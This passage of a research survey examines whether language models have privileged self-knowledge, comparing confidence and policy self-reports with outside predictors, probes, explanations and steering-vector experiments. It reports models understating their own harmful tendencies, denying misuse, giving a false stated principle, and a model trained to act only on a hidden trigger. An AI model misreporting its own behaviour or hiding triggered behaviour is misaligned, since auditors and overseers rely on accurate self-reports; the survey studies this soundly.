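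The comparison is also less demanding than Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test, in which the outside model had trained on thousands of examples of the behaviour it had to predict. Here the outside model had no such training, which may be the only reason it did worse.

The most striking result is that, on the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The model may have been predicting its own behaviour, or the request to predict a careful decision may have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully and solve it better. Naphade and colleagues themselves conjecture, from the internal workings of another model, that the introspective prompt leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which would support the second explanation.

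They also conclude that the four tasks measure distinct capabilities, because models that did well on one didn't reliably do well on the others. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, was far ahead on prompt recognition, at 60.7%, but below average on the dilemmas. The two forward-looking tasks were more closely related than this conclusion suggests, though. On both, Llama 3.3 70B came first, GPT-4.1 Mini second and Hermes 4 405B last.

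The benchmark gives some support to the idea that self-knowledge comes in several kinds. It can't show whether calibration and policy reports are two of them, because it excludes questions with right answers and has no tasks in which a model describes its general tendencies.

### Neither report requires privileged access

The third view disputes the claim that a model, if asked in the right way, has privileged access to its own internal workings, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis. The third view holds that neither calibration nor policy reports have shown this, because an observer can often tell that a question is hard, and anyone who reads the fine-tuning examples can see that they favour risk.

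*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites two philosophical accounts in which even people can report accurately on themselves without looking inward. According to Peter Carruthers, people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand other people's minds. Alex Byrne argues that people can tell whether they believe a claim by considering whether it is true.

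Applying these accounts to the two reports is a reconstruction, but each account fits one of the reports well. A model asked for P(True) evaluates whether Jefferson was the third president, not its own state of belief, which is close to Byrne's procedure. A model that describes itself as risk-seeking may have inferred this from the choices in its training examples, as it would for anyone else who made those choices, which is what Carruthers' account would suggest.

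Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's self-report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation that is *about* another representation. They give the example of judging whether a text is positive or negative, which fails the second condition. A model uses its internal states for this, as for every task, but nobody would call that introspection. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the first condition, but not that it meets the second, because a model could predict its own behaviour just by simulating its normal processing.

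Lindsey similarly requires that a model internally register a fact about its own state before putting that fact into words. He admits that his experiments offer only indirect evidence that this happens. A model could be well calibrated and describe its policy perfectly without meeting this requirement.

Comşa and Shanahan think a useful concept of introspection can require much less. The report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process must connect that state or mechanism to the report. Their example of a failure is Google's Gemini describing how it wrote a poem about elephants. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. It was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. Their example of a success is the temperature test, because the temperature affected the style of the model's sentence and the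 style led to the report.

They also describe how a confidence report could qualify as introspective. A model could sample several answers to a question, measure how similar they were, and report low uncertainty if they agreed. This report would meet Comşa and Shanahan's conditions for introspection, but Song and colleagues reject their definition because an outsider with access to the model could do the same.

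Policy reports are harder to classify, and Comşa and Shanahan don't discuss them. Suppose that fine-tuning on lotteries separately teaches a model to gamble and to associate itself with the words "risk-seeking". The model's report would be accurate, but its taste for risk wouldn't have caused the report. Both would only share a cause in the training data, so the report would fail the second condition. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the model's taste for risk without also teaching it new words for itself. Vaugrante and colleagues' realignment experiment doesn't quite rule it out, because the second round of fine-tuning could have changed the behaviour and the self-rating independently.

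The same policy report can also pass one test of privileged access and fail another. Song and colleagues compare the model with a third party who has no special knowledge of the situation and no more computation than the model. An auditor who hasn't seen the fine-tuning data might need to run 100 lotteries to learn what the model can report in one word, so the report could count as introspection under this test, if a taste for risk counts as an internal state. Binder and colleagues give the outsider the training data, and the report fails their test. Some of the disagreement over privileged access is therefore about which outsider to compare the model with. Under either definition, a reliable report would be valuable to an auditor without the data.

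### Two imagined models

Two imagined cases help show what evidence would separate the views. Model D gambles on 85 of 100 lotteries, but when asked how often it takes the risky option, its answer is 20%. On trivia it is well calibrated and its confidence is informative, since it gets 90% right when it is 90% confident and 50% right when it is 50% confident.

We would expect this result on the two-ability view, but it wouldn't settle the matter. The experimenter should next ask Model D what it would choose in particular lotteries. If its predictions are right, it knows its individual choices and fails only to see what they have in common. A defender of the one-ability view could accept that, since generalising over many cases is an extra step. If its predictions are wrong, the one-ability view is much harder to defend, because predicting a choice and predicting whether a trivia answer is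 correct each concern a single prompt, and it is easier to tell whether a choice is risky than whether an answer is true. Model D might be well calibrated on trivia because it recognises hard questions, as the third view suggests.

Model D might also know that it gambles but describe itself as cautious because its training as an assistant favours such descriptions. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The experimenter would need to make a flattering answer less likely, for example by asking the model which of two situations would lead it to take more risks.

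Model E has the opposite problem. It correctly reports that it gambles on 85% of lotteries, but it gives 95% confidence to every trivia answer and gets only 60% right. Its confidence is too high and, being the same for every answer, doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Rescaling the numbers might be enough for an overconfident model that ranked its answers well, but it would not fix this second fault.

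Model E is weaker evidence for two abilities than it looks. It may be able to predict its own answers but wrongly rate them as true, like the model that always names Monroe. The experimenter could check by asking it to predict its answers without judging them. If it can, the fault is in its knowledge of history rather than its self-knowledge. Its correct policy report doesn't reveal much either, since the report could summarize the fine-tuning data.

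Finding both patterns in models of the same kind would be more informative. If one ability produced both reports and one report was merely harder, weaker models would fail at the harder one, and no model would fail only at the easier one. Models D and E together would rule out that simple version of the one-ability view. Both reports could still draw on a common core of self-knowledge, with a policy report also requiring the model to generalise and a confidence report also requiring it to judge what is true.

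### Where the views disagree about the facts

The three views disagree partly about what counts as introspection, which no experiment can settle, and partly about two questions of fact.

One question is whether a model can predict its own correctness, or describe its own policy, better than an outside model with the same evidence. If outside models do equally well at both, the third view is right for practical purposes, and the disagreement between the other two is about forms of inference that any capable model could carry out. If the model has an advantage at only one of the two tasks, that would be a reason to treat them separately.

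The second question is whether a model's reports about what it knows and how it behaves rest on the same information inside the model. The one-ability view predicts that disrupting this information should damage both reports, and that training a model to give one should improve the other. The two-ability view predicts that each could change without the other. The answer to the first question doesn't decide the second, because the two reports could share a source that outsiders can also use, or rely on separate sources that only the model can use.

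## Does a model know itself better than an outside model does?

A model can score well on a test of self-knowledge by recognising which questions are hard for every model, or by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Its score must therefore be compared with an outside model's score on the same task before it can count as evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues made this comparison for short outputs and found that Llama 70B predicted its own outputs better than GPT-4o predicted them. When models judge whether their answers are correct or describe their general habits, their advantage over an outside model is much smaller and often absent.

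A fair comparison gives the outside model the same evidence. If a model learns to predict its own success from a record of its past answers, the outside model should learn from that record too. The two should also be about equally good at the task, which is harder to arrange. Otherwise, the model could beat a weaker outside model without any special information about itself, or lose to a stronger one despite having some.

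One remedy is to have two models, A and B, each predict both sets of results. If A is simply the better predictor, it will beat B on B's results as well as on its own. If each model has information about itself, each will do relatively better at home. The two leads can be added together:

home advantage = (A's score on A − B's score on A) + (B's score on B − A's score on B)

If A scores three points higher than B on both, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0. A positive sum means the models predicted themselves better than their general skill would explain.

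### Two models with different training text

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model had a higher average P(IK) on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other did. General difficulty can't explain this, because both models got the same questions.

The training records could explain it, though, since each model learned P(IK) from its own successes and failures. If A's record showed that A was good at opera and bad at football, any model could have learned this from it.

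When Kadavath and colleagues swapped the records, the two models predicted A's results equally well, but B predicted its own results slightly better than A predicted them, with an AUROC 0.026 higher. The findings were similar when they tested only the questions on which the two models differed. They call these findings "mixed but encouraging". The evidence is weak, because it comes from a single pair of models and it is unclear why only B predicted itself better.

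### Llama and Qwen predict each other

A larger study found effects of about the same size, but the researchers drew the opposite conclusion. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open-weight models of similar size, to predict their own results and each other's. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. In one version, as with P(IK), the predictor saw only the question. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 past results and tested it on about 3,500 other questions.

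Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well. AUROC is more informative, because a constant prediction scores only 0.5. The table gives the AUROCs for three pairs of models and the resulting home advantage. "A on B" means A's predictions of B's results.

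| Model A | Model B | Predictor saw | A on A | B on A | B on B | A on B | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | +0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | Question and response | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.875 | −0.033 |
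| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Question and response | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.804 | −0.028 |

When the predictors saw only the question, all three pairs had a small home advantage. For the two largest models, it was almost the same size as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. With 3,500 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance, although they all point the same way, which is suggestive.

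Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. In each of the three question-only comparisons, one of the two models was better at predicting both its own results and the other's. Someone who only wants a reliable confidence score should therefore use the better predictor, whichever model gave the answers.

When the predictors also saw the response, models were at a disadvantage in judging their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B was much better than Llama3-70B at telling Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right. Knowledge helps a model find another model's mistakes more than its own, because a model that knows the right answer will usually have given it. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models were better at judging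 a smaller model's answers than their own.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including itself. This general predictor judged Qwen3-8B's responses with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model that wasn't in its training data, than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's record (0.876 against 0.853). The general predictor had eight times as many examples to learn from, but an outsider can have this advantage in practice, since anyone can collect the results of many models, whereas a model's information about itself, if it has any, covers only one.

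Knowing which model had given an answer helped. In a version that was given the question and only the letter of the chosen answer, leaving out the model's name reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Models have individual strengths and weaknesses, but an outside model can learn about them from past results.

### How agreement between models hides an advantage

When two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, each can predict the other's results quite well by predicting its own. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has any information about its own results that the other lacks.

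Suppose Models F and G answer the same 1,000 questions. On 800 they are both right or both wrong, and on the other 200 only one of them is right. F predicts whether its own answers are right, and is correct for 90% of the 800 and 60% of the 200. G also predicts F's results, and is correct for 90% of the 800 but only 50% of the 200, the rate expected by chance. Like G, Model H has no information specific to F, but it estimates difficulty better and is correct for 93% of the 800.

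| Predictor of F's results | Correct out of 800 shared results | Correct out of 200 differing results | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| G | 720 | 100 | 820 |
| H | 744 | 100 | 844 |

F leads G by ten percentage points on the differing results but by only two points overall. H beats F overall, even though only F has special information. A researcher who compared only the totals for F and H would conclude that F had no advantage in predicting itself.

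Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that real models agree about this much. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On average, a pair of these models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, instead of asking the models for predictions. To predict Llama's results, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations at the end of each question and another on Gemma's activations for the same question. Both probes learned from Llama's record of right and wrong answers, as in Kadavath and colleagues' swapped training.

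On the full tests, probes on Llama's and Qwen's own activations did no better than probes on another model's. Gemma's own probe had a small advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so those activations may simply contain better information about the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On three sets of factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions than another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On two sets of maths problems, a model's own activations had no such advantage.

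They give the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is a share of the possible improvement:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) ÷ (1 − outside AUROC)

The raw differences are smaller. In a version of the test that added a fourth, larger model as a possible outsider, Gemma's lead on trivia questions was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe, which is chance level, and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The scores are averages over the network's layers, including early ones that carry little information. At the best layer the lead was 0.081, but Gemma's own AUROC was only about 0.56.

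The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Activations indicating that Llama will succeed normally suggest that Gemma will too, but on the selected questions they suggest the opposite, because exactly one of the two models is right. Gemma's lead may therefore come partly from misleading signals in Llama's activations. The lead is still evidence that the activations contain some information specific to each model. If they reflected only the difficulty of the question, the two probes should have done about equally badly.

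The contrast between facts and maths is plausible. Whether a model can name the third president depends on what its training text contained and what it retained, which vary from model to model. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem than on the model. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, which Ashuach and colleagues think reflects the retrieval of facts from memory. But much of the information the probes used was simple. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each trivia question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 75% of their performance above chance.

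A user couldn't easily benefit from this advantage, since finding the questions that only one model gets right requires the answer key. A probe also shows only that a model's activations contain information, which the model may not use when it states its confidence. So models may have slightly better information about their own factual knowledge than an outsider, but Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that this information adds little to their predictions.

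### Predicting general habits

An outsider can predict a model's behaviour by assuming it acts like other models. Blandfort and Pawar compared this method with self-prediction on nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, sycophancy, academic knowledge, cheating to get a high score, misuse, lying under pressure and misconduct by AI agents. They used nine models from six companies and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries.

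For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour under many conditions and correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction. The table gives the average correlations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
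| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, from the exact questions (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped the model a great deal, but being asked about itself didn't help. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the general question may not be better, but there is no sign that it is worse.

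Blandfort and Pawar found that the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. This comparison is slightly unfair, because averaging removes some of the random error in the predictions. They also compared each model's predictions individually with every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the predictions were hardly more accurate for the model that made them.

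The correlation of 0.53 isn't a standard that self-prediction has to meet, since it comes from measuring what other models actually did under the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there was to know about each model in particular:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the other models account for 56% of the real variation, and 44% is specific to this model.

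On the test of academic knowledge, the specific share was only about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge would add little there, which helps explain why Xiao and colleagues found so little advantage on questions from the same exam.

The share was far higher, up to about 97%, on evaluations of whether agents follow policies. Two of the nine evaluations, both with a large specific share, came from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents. On these two, models that saw the exact test material predicted their own rates with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 when the question was about agents in general. Other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's rates about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so these results are not clear evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the start of what could be a long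 interaction, so part of the difficulty may have been forecasting how it would develop.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether a model's predictions add anything to the other models' average behaviour. With the exact questions, the predictions added a little (partial correlation 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). But some of this gain may come from understanding the questions well, which an outside model could also do.

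A model could be bad at describing itself because it has never seen its own record. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates under some conditions and asked them to predict their rates under the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The models were no better at using their own record than at using another model's.

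The three largest models described themselves no better than the smaller ones on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement. They did seem better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general.

A model can have the information it needs and still describe itself poorly. On a test of misuse, models nearly always denied that they would do anything harmful, but their answers about agents in general varied with the situation. Blandfort and Pawar then asked which of two situations would make the behaviour more likely, which a model can answer without admitting to anything, and the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. But models had also shown much less denial when predicting what agents in general would do, so the improvement may reflect general knowledge that the direct question had suppressed.

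These results don't contradict Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which a model described the risk-seeking behaviour it had acquired in fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied models as their developers released them, with no unusual habits deliberately added, and a description of a typical assistant may be fairly accurate for such models.

### Training a model on its own record

Binder and colleagues' models had to be trained before they could predict their own behaviour well, so Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. These models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved.

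Suppose a model gives in to the user on 30% of law questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to report 30%, but also lowers the real rate to 20%. The report is now ten percentage points too high, even though the model learned what it was taught. The researchers could measure the new rate and retrain the model, but that might change the rate again. Binder and colleagues had noticed a similar shift in Llama.

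The improvements were also narrow. Training on rates improved a model's direct reports of such rates but not its predictions from the exact test questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions of single outputs but not of general tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation. When a model reads a quoted prompt, its activations may already represent the answer it would give, and fine-tuning only has to connect that representation to the report. But a single run through the network doesn't represent how often the model gives in across hundreds of law questions, so fine-tuning can only teach it that rate as a fact, which may go out of date.

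Llama could have privileged access to the next animal it would name but not to its general habits. This is a hypothesis, since these experiments measured only what the models did, but it would explain why Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage and Blandfort and Pawar did not. The choice of questions also matters, because other models' average behaviour is a strong basis for predicting sycophancy but would be little help in predicting how Llama continues an arbitrary list of animals.

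### Explanations by the model and by an outsider

A model's explanation of a decision applies to more than one output but is narrower than a description of a general habit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's other decisions. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. The observer, another language model, sees the description, judgement and explanation, then predicts what the first model would decide about a similar patient. In most of the datasets, the two descriptions differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

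The study covered 18 models, five observers and 7,000 pairs of cases, on topics that included health, income, employment and moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues measured how far an explanation reduced the observers' errors:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, where 100% would mean that the explanation made every prediction correct. The explanations therefore contained useful information about how the models decide.

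However, any sensible explanation might help, even if its author doesn't know how the model works. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The table shows the results for the three best models in each family. Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
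|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In all five model families, a model's own explanation helped observers predict its decisions statistically significantly better than another model's explanation did, but the other model's explanation provided most of the same benefit. Suppose observers correctly predict 70% of a GPT-5 model's decisions without an explanation. The gains in the table imply that they would predict about 80.8% with the model's own explanation and about 79.5% with another model's.

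One pair of cases shows how a model's own explanation can help observers predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude pointed to a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The second case described someone with more education who had been at the company for longer, and the two models disagreed about whether this person would leave. All five observers predicted the model's answer to the second case correctly when they had its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

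Models that reason in writing before they answer could gain an advantage from that reasoning, which the outside explainer can't see. This isn't the kind of inner access that most researchers mean by introspection. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it may account for some of the difference. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason in writing first and still had a small lead. In a separate comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both models kept their lead with reasoning turned off.

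Mayne and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Their test doesn't establish this, because the outside explainer was given only one of the model's decisions, whereas Binder and colleagues' outsider was trained on thousands. An outsider given hundreds of Claude's decisions about employees might have detected how much weight Claude gave to low pay and written an equally good explanation.

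A model's explanation can also be badly wrong. In the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the stated principle, in effect a policy report, was false. Models' own explanations also had their smallest advantage on these moral dilemmas, at 0.9 points.

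### Why a policy report can fail the test and still be useful

An outsider who reads the fine-tuning examples can predict a model's preference for risk as well as the model can, so the model's report of that preference fails the test for privileged access. The report is still true if the model often chooses risky options, even though an outsider could have reached the same conclusion.

A tie doesn't show whether the model has privileged access, because the model might detect its taste for risk internally while the outsider infers it from the data. If the model beats a well-informed outsider, that is evidence of privileged access.

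Whether a model's self-report is useful depends on what other information the auditor has. A company that buys access to a model usually can't see the fine-tuning data, so it can't repeat the outsider's inference. If the model reports that it is risk-seeking, the company has a reason to test how it chooses between lotteries.

Even an auditor with the fine-tuning data might learn something from a model's self-report, because the data show what the developers tried to teach the model, not what it learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of a model during one fine-tuning run, some of which had not yet clearly acquired the behaviour. An outsider with only the training data would have described all five the same way.

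There is less reason to ask a model about itself when the auditor has a good record of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's outside analyst made better use of such records than the models themselves did. A model's admission that it likes to gamble is a reason to investigate, but a model that claims to be cautious still needs to be tested on lotteries. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

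## Do the two kinds of report rest on the same information?

A model's confidence reports and policy reports could both be accurate and still come from unrelated processes, so accuracy alone can't show whether they share a source. Researchers have to find out what each report depends on inside the model. They have done this for both kinds, but in separate studies with different models and methods.

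### What GPT-3's stated confidence rests on

Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, then considered three explanations for its success. GPT-3 might be copying out its token probabilities, using simple cues to difficulty such as the size of the numbers, or using features of the questions and answers that it already represented before this training.

GPT-3 must have used something besides the probability of its own answer when it stated its confidence, although it may have used that probability too. If it had only copied the probability, the two measures should have gone wrong on the same problems. But on questions with several right answers, the stated confidence had a much lower error. On multiplication and division, Lin and colleagues compared the two measures' errors task by task and found only a moderate correlation.

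To test the cues, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features were the number of digits, the operation and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). They trained it on the same addition and subtraction problems as GPT-3.

To look for features that existed before the confidence training, they took the embedding (a numerical representation) of each question and answer from a version of GPT-3 without that training. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the embedding whether the answer was right.

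The table shows the squared error and the calibration error of each method, both in percentage terms. Lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, squared error | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, squared error | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3, words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Difficulty cues | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
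| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

The paper's main results and its comparison with the cues give different scores for what looks like the same GPT-3 model, probably because the main results are for the version that wrote percentages and the comparison is for the version that used words. The paper doesn't mention the switch, but all four scores in the comparison match those it lists elsewhere for the word version.

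The switch makes the result look slightly more consistent than it is. GPT-3 did better than the cues on all four measures when it used words, though by only 0.7 on one of them. When it used percentages, it did better on three and slightly worse on the fourth. In both cases, these cues don't fully explain GPT-3's confidence.

The cues were also a weak baseline. On Multiply-divide they did worse than a constant guess, which had a squared error of 15.3. The regression was fitted to addition and subtraction, so it had little basis for predicting how hard division would be. The test therefore rules out a short list of cues, but a better predictor of difficulty might have matched GPT-3 without using any information about the model.

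The probe had a lower squared error than a constant guess on both sets of questions, so some information about correctness was present before the confidence training. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They didn't remove the information to see whether GPT-3's stated confidence changed, so GPT-3 may not have used it. The embedding also covered both the question and the answer, so the probe may have picked up signs that "8 × 64 = 512" looks right, which is information about arithmetic and not about GPT-3.

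### Recognising a name and retrieving a fact

P(IK) is different because the model has no answer to inspect. The estimate may come from the mechanism in the case study that Lindsey cites, which detected whether the model knew of something and worked separately from the retrieval of facts about it. Lindsey interprets this mechanism as a self-modelling circuit, connected parts of the network that let a model answer a question about its knowledge without inspecting its own activations. For example, the model could recognise a chemist's name and claim to know where she was born before retrieving her birthplace.

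Recognition would usually be a good guide, since a model tends to know more about people who appear often in its training text. It would mislead the model about a famous chemist whose birthplace the text rarely mentions. The case study alone doesn't show that P(IK) rests on recognition, but if it does, we should find errors of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues' models could also predict their success on arithmetic problems, which contain no names to recognise.

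If a model judges whether it can answer a trivia question mainly by recognising names, its report about gambling could hardly use the same information, since a name's familiarity is unrelated to a taste for risk. The two reports could then come from one ability only if they shared some later step, such as turning an internal signal into a statement about oneself.

### How little it takes to produce a policy report

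Research on the source of policy reports relies heavily on low-rank adapters, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a large table of weights W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables, A and B:

output = Wx + (α ÷ r) × B(Ax)

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of A and B, and α is a fixed scaling number. At rank 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of that column to the layer's output. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while training a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000.

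A steering vector, like those that Kocielnik and colleagues added to models' activations, is simpler still, because it is the same whatever the input.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* used both methods to repeat three of Betley and colleagues' experiments. One model learned to gamble, another learned to write insecure code, and a third learned a game called Make Me Say, in which it tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying the word itself. The researchers then asked each model about its policy and counted the replies that showed awareness of it.

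| Policy | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say ("ring") | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say ("spring") | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The single-layer figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, one small adapter or one vector did nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole network. Such a small change probably makes use of abilities the model already has rather than building a new ability to describe itself.

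### A vector that changes both the choice and the word

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest why so little is enough. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on several tasks, including risky and safe choices. Each adapter had a rank of 64, so it could have added many different lists of numbers depending on the text.

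In practice, each adapter that Wang and colleagues examined added almost the same thing every time. They recorded what it added at 40 points, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. They compared these additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1. The adapter had in effect become a steering vector, and steering vectors that they trained from scratch worked about as well.

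They hypothesise that the model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its circuits use these representations. Fine-tuning on lotteries would then strengthen the representation of risk, making the model both gamble more and call itself risk-seeking. For the model trained to play safe, the ten words that the vector most directly promoted included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Russian words for reduction, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

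Lindsey takes the risk experiment as a sign that policy reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. His own definition of introspection gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that if stimulating a model made it answer "love" to a question about its thoughts, the answer wouldn't show awareness, because the stimulation would only have pushed the model to say the word. A vector that promotes words about risk could make a model answer "risk" in the same way, especially when the question is "risk or safety?" Wang and colleagues added their trained vector at the last token before the answer, which makes this explanation more plausible.

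Such a report would still depend on the cause of the behaviour. Without the vector, the model would neither gamble nor output the word "risky". But the model could produce that word without any process that inspects its tendency to take risks.

Behaviour and self-description can also change separately. Kocielnik and colleagues built their vectors from descriptions of personalities instead of choices, and these vectors changed models' questionnaire scores but not their gambling. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only after a certain trigger. The model learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but its answers about whether it had such a trigger were worse than the original model's.

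Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that such breaks are to be expected. In their view, nothing in particular makes the model's representation of a behaviour active when someone asks the model about itself, and its extensive training as an assistant favours stock replies such as "I am helpful and harmless". Their adapter keeps the representation active, and the reports disappeared when they replaced that representation with a random direction. Adding vectors during the reply, without training an adapter, didn't reproduce the adapter's effect on the one dataset they tried.

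A constant vector like this might also explain P(IK), even though P(IK) has to vary from question to question and the vector contains no information about which questions are hard. In Wang and colleagues' trigger experiment, the vector was the same for every prompt, yet the model gambled only when the trigger was present. The vector seems to have changed which parts of the prompt the model attended to. A constant vector might similarly bring out information about difficulty that the model already has.

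### Whether each policy has its own representation

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* also compares two learned policies, gambling and writing insecure code. The researchers trained a separate copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each policy and derived three vectors from each copy. The cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors were small, from −0.27 to 0.19. When the researchers removed the insecure-code directions from the gambling vectors, at least 92% of the replies about risk were still self-aware. One policy's vectors produced reports of the other policy only 10% to 22% of the time. The paper concludes that behavioural self-awareness is specific to each domain.

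If reports about risk and reports about code have nothing in common, it seems unlikely that either shares much with P(IK). But low similarity between two vectors doesn't show that they do different things, because vectors that do the same thing can also have low similarity. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same mathematical function from different random starting points, the vectors weren't very similar to one another.

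The removal test adds little because the vectors are almost perpendicular, so removing one from another leaves the second nearly unchanged. Even at the most extreme cosine similarity, −0.27, 96% of the second vector's length remains.

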